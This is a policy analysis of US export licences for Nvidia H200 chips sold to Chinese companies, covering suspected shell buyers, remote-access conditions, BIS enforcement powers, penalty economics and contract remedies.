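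All four companies named in the table are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS approved their licences. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this called into question whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the applications. Being on the Pentagon's list, which is separate from the Entity List, does not automatically make a company a restricted party under the January rule. But the rule also bars military end users, listed or not. The approvals imply that BIS did not consider these four companies military end users, and BIS has not explained its reasoning.

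Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took the opposite view, saying BIS appeared to have approved about one chip in four rather than everything it received. But a low approval rate does not necessarily mean careful screening. If a company asks for 300,000 chips and the cap is 75,000, BIS will approve a quarter of the request however closely it looks at the customer.

Nvidia said the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". AMD said it complied with US export law. A BIS spokesperson said several agencies are consulted on each decision and that Congress had received information on both refusals and approvals.

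### What is known of the final terms

The January rule, the reported caps, the 25% payment and the requirement for testing in the United States are public, but the terms of the individual licences are not.

It is not known whether BIS softened the KYC requirement that Nvidia refused in February or Nvidia accepted it as written. It is also not known how often a buyer must report, whether it must let an auditor in, or how the licences treat customers who sign up after the chips arrive.

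The lists of remote users are not public either. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu all have large cloud businesses, so their lists could be very long. They could also be empty, if the companies told the exporters they would use all the chips for their own models. BIS could easily review an empty list, but it would have to rely much more on the buyer's promise that nobody else will log in.

### Licensed companies with empty offices

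Some of the approved companies were hard to find. BIS had allowed New Matrix to build H200s into AI servers. *New York Times* reporters visited the company's registered address on the north-western edge of Beijing and found a bare grey building with wires hanging where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi, Trump yönetiminden vizeyi alan Çinli şirketlerin*, a Turkish newspaper's translation of the investigation).

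New Matrix was 17 months old. Chinese company records linked its owners to a private equity fund that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts thought the company might be a front for businesses linked to that fund. The newspaper had reported in September that the registered office of another approved company, Maginfra, also appeared deserted. Analysts suspected that Maginfra was connected to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

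The established facts in these licensed-chip cases are the approvals, the empty premises and the ownership details in company records. Analysts infer that the companies are fronts, and the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, went further and called both of them "fake". Neither company replied to the newspaper. Nobody has been charged, and there is no public evidence that either company received chips or that any went to a forbidden user.

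An empty registered address is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a company may register in one place and work in another. Such a company could easily resolve the doubt by giving BIS the address of its workshop, where an officer could see in one visit whether it had the equipment to assemble thousands of servers. BIS makes few such visits before it grants a licence, and it has not said whether it checked either of these companies.

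Links to a blacklisted owner would not necessarily have disqualified them. While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, an unlisted company is not restricted just because a listed company owns it. BIS could still have refused the licences, because case-by-case review lets officials consider ownership.

According to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), a machine-written digest of press reports, both companies had licences to assemble servers for other customers. They would then act as distributors and would have to pass the condition on remote users to the final buyer. If an assembler is a shell, the exporter cannot rely on it to pass on the licence terms or to send back an honest customer list. Even a genuine final buyer might never have seen the conditions.

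The Commerce Department replied that it carefully assesses the national security risks of every application. It also said it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement staff in 2026. Those figures cover its enforcement in general, not its vetting of New Matrix.

Nvidia argued that it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology. That argument is about what the military would want and does not show who New Matrix's customers were. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, said she doubted that either the department or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that companies followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*.

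### Two H200s at a university in Xi'an

Northwestern Polytechnical University belongs to a group of Chinese universities known for defence research and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it published a procurement record for two H200s. It had bought them for its management school from a local company, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000). These details come from a Reuters report cited in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University* (Leong, 2026).

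The purchase is well documented because the university announced it, but the record does not show how the reseller got the chips. If they came from a licensed shipment, someone in the supply chain resold them to a restricted party, and the licence conditions would have failed. If the chips were smuggled in, the January conditions never applied to them.

This is not an example of forbidden remote access in either case, since the university has the chips itself. Two accelerators are also too few to train a large model. But the record does show that a listed university could buy H200s from a local reseller and was not worried about saying so in public. Such a university has less reason to rent the same chips through a front company. It might still prefer renting for a large job, as buying 1,000 chips at that price would cost about $61 million.

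### Kimi K3 and chips in Thailand

Most of what is publicly known about Chinese developers' remote use of American chips concerns data centres in other countries. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with benchmark scores close to those of the newest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and using it remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand, according to *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

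The accusation combines an alleged illegal export with a rental that may have been lawful. At that time, a Thai company with no Chinese parent could generally buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Moonshot. If someone had lied about the buyer to get the chips to Thailand, the export would have been illegal, whoever used them. The EAR also forbid using goods known to have been exported illegally, so whether Moonshot itself broke the rules would depend on what it knew. The official made the statement without coordinating with the Commerce Department, and the party in Thailand remains unnamed.

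A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began a review of how Chinese AI companies were getting access to Nvidia chips abroad. They drew up one list of countries where black markets supplied chips to China and another of countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because it covered legal business.

BIS needed to compile such a list in August 2026, which suggests it lacked complete information about the rental market. No rule had required operators to report ordinary Chinese customers. The Commerce Department had also shelved its own draft rules, including one to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Stanciuc noted doubts about whether BIS could regulate cloud services. The November rule avoided that problem by applying to the chips rather than to cloud services. Thailand is one of the five countries it singled out.

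Kimi K3 suggests how much a company can gain from renting chips abroad. If Moonshot trained the model in Thailand, it obtained one of the world's best models without any chips entering China. The public evidence does not establish where Moonshot trained it or on how many chips. The case is not a test of the January conditions, because nobody has claimed that Moonshot used chips licensed for China.

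### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, was suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. Nvidia was one of its suppliers.

For remote access, the resignation matters mainly because the supplier was supposed to check on Megaspeed's customers. Under the arrangements of the time, it was the company best placed to ask about them, since it could refuse to deliver more chips. A close relationship between its chief executive and someone who had worked for Megaspeed is a conflict of interest, whether or not it affected any decision.

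In a headline on *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, The Information alleges that Huang's ties to Alice Huang enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. At $60,000 each, that would be over 116,000 chips, about 150 times the number of H200s that now triggers the licence requirement for a single data centre. But the sales total does not identify the users, and nobody has published Megaspeed's customer list.

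It is also unclear whether Megaspeed broke a rule by renting out chips. Export controls at the time did not generally forbid renting lawfully bought chips to ordinary Chinese companies. Moving the chips to China without a licence would have been smuggling, and knowingly serving a military-intelligence user could have broken older rules.

In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. BIS had been studying the rental market since August, so the scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its purpose. In a case like Megaspeed's, the supplier would now have to ask the operator for its checks on who owns its customers.

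Nvidia had already begun to screen more strictly. In July it removed more than half of its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers, according to The Next Web. Nvidia has not published its criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether it removed companies with suspicious users or those too small to be worth investigating.

### What outsiders can and cannot find out

Reporters found the empty offices by visiting companies' registered addresses. They could check only the companies whose names they had, because BIS had not published the list of approved buyers. If BIS published buyers' names when it granted licences, journalists, competitors and researchers could do some of this checking at no cost to BIS. Exporters would object that this reveals their customers, and Beijing could put pressure on the companies named. But the House committee has now released much of this information,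 months after the approvals.

The same approach would not work for remote users. Publishing a cloud company's customer list would do far more commercial harm, and visiting a customer's office reveals little about which chips its engineers use. The known cases are therefore a skewed sample. Shell offices and university purchases leave public traces, such as a company registration or a procurement notice, but when a forbidden user logs in through an approved customer, the traces are in the data centre's logs and the customer's contracts, which outsiders never see.

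The lack of any proven breach of the remote-access conditions is only weak evidence that buyers are complying. Licensed chips had been arriving in large numbers for only about three months when Nvidia stopped shipping. Many may still be in storage in Hong Kong, and some users may not have started using theirs.

The empty offices raise doubts only about how BIS vetted two apparent assemblers among the twenty or more companies it approved. The public record would look the same whether Tencent or ByteDance screened every customer carefully or screened none.

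An audit could settle some of this quickly. In the earlier sampling example, examining 59 accounts could be enough to expose poor screening. If BIS or an independent auditor examined 59 accounts at each of the first data centres and published only the totals, outsiders would learn more about compliance than they have from a year of news reports, and no customer would have to be named publicly.

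## What can be done after a breach

Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen buys 5,000 H200s under one American export licence. It tells the exporter that it has no military customers, and the exporter certifies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that no restricted party will get remote access. Six months after delivery, the cloud company's sales director knowingly rents 1,000 of the chips to a military research institute for a year. An engineering firm signs the contract and opens the account, so the institute's name appears nowhere in the cloud company's records.

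### Who could notice, and who must report it

The sales director and some of the staff at the engineering firm and the institute know about the breach. Anyone else would need some luck to discover it. An auditor might ask why a small engineering firm needs 1,000 accelerators, or the institute's engineers might reveal where they work when asking the exporter for technical help.

BIS has few people to look for breaches. In July 2026 its head told Congress that the agency had 299 enforcement positions and 25 enforcement officials overseas (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said they had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked for money to increase the positions to 669 and the overseas officials to 65.

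Informants could help. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill on the House Foreign Affairs Committee's agenda in April 2026, would give them 10–30% of the fines collected in cases worth more than $1 million, according to *Action Alert* (2026) by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill. An informant would receive between $5.4 million and $16.2 million from a $54 million fine. But an engineer in Shenzhen would get nothing if BIS could not collect the fine, and might face espionage charges at home. The reward would probably appeal more to the exporter's American staff.

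The exporter must report the breach to BIS once it learns of it. Whether the cloud company must also report it is less clear. The *Penalties* section of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the EAR, places the duty to report changes on anyone who made a statement "to the Department of Commerce". The cloud company made its statements only to the exporter, so it probably has no duty to write to BIS unless its contract or a licence condition creates one. Staying silent is still risky, because the ban on misleading BIS through another person also covers concealing a material fact.

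Once the exporter learns of a breach, for example from an auditor, even a routine repair for the cloud company could be a violation. The Act forbids anyone to service, sell or finance an exported item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it, unless they get authorisation.

### What BIS would have to prove

Given its opinions of 2009 and 2014, BIS could not simply charge the cloud company with exporting computing power without a licence. It would have to base its case on the licence or on what the companies said to get it, and would need evidence that:

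1. the chips were among the 5,000 shipped under the licence
2. the institute was a restricted party
3. somebody gave the institute access to those chips.

Serial numbers and scheduler records could establish the first point, and the institute's work or its place on a US list could establish the second. The third is the hardest to establish because only the engineering firm appears in the logs. BIS would need messages between the firm and the institute, a traceable payment, or a witness.

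BIS can impose a civil penalty under the Act without proving wilfulness, although some charges it might choose, such as evasion, depend on intent or knowledge. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. The sales director's messages might be enough to prove this, if prosecutors could obtain them.

The Act lets BIS demand records and summon witnesses, and an American court can punish a refusal as contempt. These powers work well against an exporter in California, but abroad BIS may investigate only in ways "consistent with applicable law", and Chinese law restricts what the cloud company can hand over.

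The government has five years to bring a case. If the exporter made a false certification in March 2026, a case based on it would normally have to begin by March 2031, when the H200s may still be running. A later rental could be a new violation. Another bill that FDD Action supports would extend the period to ten years.

### Who can be punished

| Party | Possible violation | What the US could do in practice |
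|---|---|---|
| American exporter | False certification, or breach of the licence | Fine it, revoke its licence or stop it from exporting |
| Cloud company | Misleading BIS through the exporter, or breach of a condition directed at it | Cut off its supplies, and collect a fine if it has assets within reach |
| Sales director | The same acts, if wilful | Indict him, and arrest him if he travels to a country that will extradite him |
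| Engineering firm | Evasion, or helping with the breach | Cut off its supplies |
| Military institute | Using the chips while knowing of the violation | Very little, particularly if it is already on the Entity List |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* page lists a maximum civil fine of $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount usually rises with inflation every January, but the 2025 figure still applied in 2026 because a government shutdown left no price data for October 2025 (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The maximum criminal fine is $1 million per violation, and individuals can also go to prison for up to 20 years.

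A convicted company must also forfeit the goods it exported illegally and the proceeds. A court could therefore order the company to forfeit the chips, but US marshals could not collect them from China. The next shipment is easier to stop. H200s for China have to pass through an American laboratory, and BIS can detain or seize goods there if it believes someone is about to export them illegally. BIS can also revoke the exporter's licence, which mainly affects chips that have not yet left.

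A denial order bars a company from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR, and bars others from taking part in such exports with it. BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without first hearing the company, and can renew it. But it can impose a fine only after giving the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing, unless the company settles. If a court convicts the cloud company, BIS can deny it export privileges for up to ten years. BIS can also extend the ban to related companies, which would make it harder for the owners to start again under another name.

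BIS and other agencies could also put the cloud company on the Entity List, which does not require a conviction or proof of a violation. The company would then be a restricted party and would need a licence for American chips and parts. The listing would not disable its 5,000 H200s, so the institute could still finish its training run.

The United States has more options if the data centre is in Malaysia or Norway. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips and a lower status under US export controls. BIS could also put the foreign companies and people involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports. These threats give a government that wants American chips for its own industry a reason to police its data centres. They add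 little against China, which already has a low status and needs licences for advanced chips. The rule also leaves unclear how much evasion a government must overlook to count as tolerating it.

### When the exporter believed a lie

The exporter in this example did not know about the institute, but BIS could still fine it because its certification was unqualified and turned out to be wrong. The law firm ArentFox Schiff saw this risk in January and expected that only exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply" would get licences.

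The exporter's liability depends on what it knew. If the exporter checked the cloud company's answers and found nothing wrong, BIS can take that into account, because the Act allows BIS to set fines according to the violator's culpability and cooperation. If the exporter ignored a warning sign, such as a customer list that never changed, BIS could treat it as having known of the breach. If the exporter knew about the institute and shipped more chips anyway, its managers could go to prison.

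BIS's case also depends on when the cloud company began planning to serve the institute. If it was already planning to do so when the exporter applied, the application contained a false statement, the licence was void from the start, and all 5,000 chips would be unlicensed exports. If the sales director had the idea six months later, the licence was valid when the chips were exported, and BIS would have a narrower case. The exporter may have no way of knowing which happened.

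Recent BIS penalties have varied widely. Peters (2026), the head of BIS's enforcement arm, told Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that BIS had fined Exyte Management $1.5 million for failing to prevent transfers within a country to companies on the Entity List. Applied Materials paid $252 million for 56 shipments of chip-making equipment, worth about $126 million, to a listed Chinese company. According to the law firm Fenwick, this was the legal maximum, and the company also accepted two audits and a suspended three-year denial order, which BIS can activate if the company breaks the settlement. The Exyte case is closer to a breach of a no-remote-access condition, because Exyte was charged with failing to stop what happened after delivery.

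The denial order would hurt a large exporter much more than the fine, because it could end most of the company's foreign sales. Exporters therefore have good reason to question buyers closely. But CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) points out that the government has been offering companies less training and outreach while penalties rise.

### What the contract can do

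The exporter can also act under its contract, without waiting for BIS. It could claim damages, stop supporting the chips or refuse to sell more.

Damages are the least promising remedy. Even if the contract sets a payment for each breach or makes the cloud company cover any fine, the exporter has to enforce the clause, and Chinese courts enforce American judgments only in some cases. Arbitration is a better choice because China has joined the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, but its courts can refuse an award that they consider contrary to the public interest. A judge might well take that view of an award that punishes a Chinese company for serving a Chinese military institute, particularly given the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

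Withdrawing support would affect the cloud company only gradually, because its chips would keep working with the software they already have. If the chips failed at about 0.45% a year, the rate at the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, the company would lose 22 or 23 of its 5,000 chips in the first year without replacements, and about 90 in four years. Losing software updates could matter more, since new models often run best on recent software, but another company could download many of the updates and pass them on.

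Refusing to sell more chips is the strongest of the three remedies, but it also costs the exporter revenue. At the start of 2026 an H200 cost Chinese buyers about $27,000, according to Techzine's *Nvidia demands full prepayment for H200 chips to China*, so turning down another order for 5,000 would lose the exporter about $135 million. A competitor might take the order. A salesperson who reports a suspicion may lose a commission, and the exporter's managers may prefer to believe the cloud company's explanation.

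Nvidia also required Chinese customers to pay in full when they ordered, with no right to cancel or get a refund. These terms protected Nvidia if Chinese regulators blocked the chips, but they leave the seller with no unpaid bill to use as leverage after delivery. The seller has more leverage if the buyer has paid for chips that have not yet shipped. A contract could let the seller withhold those chips after a breach and specify whether it may keep the money.

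The exporter could also ask the buyer for a deposit, held in a bank outside China, and keep it if an arbitrator found a breach. The exporter would then not have to collect damages in China. Techzine reports that Nvidia sometimes accepted insurance or collateral instead of cash, so buyers are already familiar with similar arrangements.

### When a breach pays

A company that cares only about money will break the condition if

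gain > chance of detection × penalty collected

To earn back $27,000 per chip in two years, the cloud company would have to charge rent of $13,500 per chip a year, or about $1.54 an hour. Renting 1,000 chips to the institute for a year would then bring in $13.5 million. This estimate is based on the purchase price, and the market rent could be higher. The same method gives $30.75 million if each chip costs roughly $61,500, the price a Chinese university paid a reseller in October.

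The maximum fine depends on which transaction BIS treats as the basis of the violation, and no published case settles this for remote access. The table shows the probability of detection at which the expected fine would equal a gain of $13.5 million, if BIS always imposed and collected the maximum. The last column uses the limits in the ECRA Penalty Increase Act, a bill that would raise them to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction.

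| Basis of the fine | Maximum now | Chance of detection needed now | Chance needed under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount, one violation | $374,474 | Not even certainty is enough | Not even certainty is enough |
| The year's rent, $13.5 million | $27 million | 50% | 25% |
| The price of the 1,000 chips, $27 million | $54 million | 25% | 12.5% |
| The price of all 5,000 chips, $135 million | $270 million | 5% | 2.5% |

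Nobody knows the chance of detection. An inspector would probably check such a large account early, but she would also have to recognise that the engineering firm is a front. If she visits in half of all years and recognises one front company in ten, the chance of detection is 5% a year. At that rate, only the largest fine in the table would offset the gain under current law, and even then the company would just break even.

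The cloud company gains $13.5 million, before the cost of electricity, only if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. If honest customers are waiting for them, it gains only the premium that the institute pays. At a 20% premium, that is $2.7 million, which a fine of $54 million would offset at a 5% chance of detection. The company therefore has the most to gain from a breach when its data centre has spare chips.

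Peters told Congress in February that the fines under the Act are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 in April to send the bill to raise fines to the full House, according to Congress Docket's legislation-tracking page *H.R. 5853* (2025). Meanwhile, BIS has been using its existing powers more. Kessler said it imposed $324 million in fines in 2025, up from $16 million the year before.

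Higher fines do not deter a cloud company that has no assets within reach of the American authorities. They would collect nothing, so any gain from a breach would outweigh the risk of a fine, even if detection were certain. Fines are more likely to deter large Chinese technology groups, which often have foreign subsidiaries, investors and bank accounts that they want to protect, than a server assembler with an empty office, which may have none.

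Such a company could still lose future supplies. At a 5% chance of detection, that loss would have to be worth more than $54 million to outweigh the $2.7 million premium, or more than $270 million to outweigh the full rent. If the company expects to make $5,000 profit on each future chip, it would have to expect to buy more than 10,800 more chips in the first case and 54,000 in the second. A buyer with a reported allowance of 75,000 chips might have that much to lose, but a small buyer would not.

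A deposit would deter it too, but to offset the $2.7 million premium, the exporter would have to hold $54 million, or 40% of the price of the whole order. An honest buyer would have to tie up the same amount.

The calculation leaves out the legal risk to individual employees and pressure from the Chinese government. A sales director who would never pay the company's fine might still worry about an American indictment if his children study abroad. If Chinese officials ask the cloud company to help the institute, refusing could hurt the company more than anything BIS can do.

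### Promises and technical controls compared

Some technical measures could work without a promise from the buyer, or catch it when the promise is false.

| | Contracts and licence conditions | Technical controls |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention or punishment | Mostly punishment, though honest screening keeps some users out | Location checks detect moved chips; bandwidth limits and renewable chip licences can slow or stop work |
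| Knowledge of the user | Can cover owners, customers and purpose, but the answers may be false | Can identify a chip, an account or a network address, but not who is behind it |
| Cost and delay | Available now; staff, lawyers and auditors cost money every year | Location checks could take about a year; secure renewable licences could take several |
| Effect on honest buyers | They disclose customers and may wait for approval | They risk false alarms and, with renewable licences, a shutdown |
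| Dependence on the buyer | Very high | Lower for features built into the chip, but the buyer still controls the building |

In the Shenzhen example, the promise failed because the sales director lied. A location check would not have helped because the chips never moved. A limit on outgoing data might have delayed the download of the finished model, but only if someone other than the cloud company controlled the equipment. Once someone had discovered the institute, a renewable chip licence could have stopped the chips within a month.

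Contract terms and location checks work better together. A contract can require a buyer to install a location check, and a failed check can give the exporter grounds to suspend deliveries before anyone has proved a breach. Members of the working group that Tang and Tran consulted valued location checks mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate, and did not expect them to stop every diversion. They were more cautious about monitoring what customers run, because that exposes much more about lawful users.

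### The case for relying on contracts

Exporters can write conditions into the next sale without waiting for new hardware. Tang and Tran report that their working group generally considered access limits for overseas data centres "quite doable", because BIS can attach them to the export. Members had in mind screened users, approved locations and auditable records. The only way to learn that a start-up in Singapore belongs to a group in Guangzhou is to ask about the people and companies involved, and a contract can require answers.

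Sellers also have leverage when chips are scarce. Nvidia had only about 700,000 H200s available in January 2026, roughly a third of what Chinese companies had ordered, according to Techzine. A buyer waiting for chips has good reason to protect its place in the queue, and may also want technical help, replacement parts and access to the next generation of chips. A seller can withhold these quickly, without a Chinese court's approval.

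BIS's policy for the H200 relies on this kind of arrangement. ArentFox Schiff quotes Kessler as saying that sales to China "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. Selling nothing would mean the United States gives up both the revenue and any right to ask who uses the chips. Waiting for secure hardware would mean giving up both for several years.

### The case against

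American leverage inside China is "inherently limited", as Tang and Tran put it. The buyer controls the building, the logs and the staff, and the Chinese government controls who may see them. The buyer's promise is least reliable when its government wants to help the user. By the time BIS has proved a breach, the institute may already have copied the model weights, and a fine would not recover them.

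The leverage also depends on future sales, which neither government is protecting. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing has made some companies buy Chinese chips in a 70:30 ratio to get approval for foreign ones, and has told them to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They warn that each new layer of monitoring can push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers sooner, shortening the time in which American conditions have any effect.

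The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped licensed sales of Hopper chips to China in November, and that Congress was on track in December to pass the defence bill with its temporary ban on Blackwells. A Shenzhen cloud company that expects no more chips has little to lose by breaking a no-remote-access clause and renting out the ones it has. The clause is a much stronger deterrent for a Norwegian operator that hopes to buy Blackwells every year, because a breach could end those purchases.
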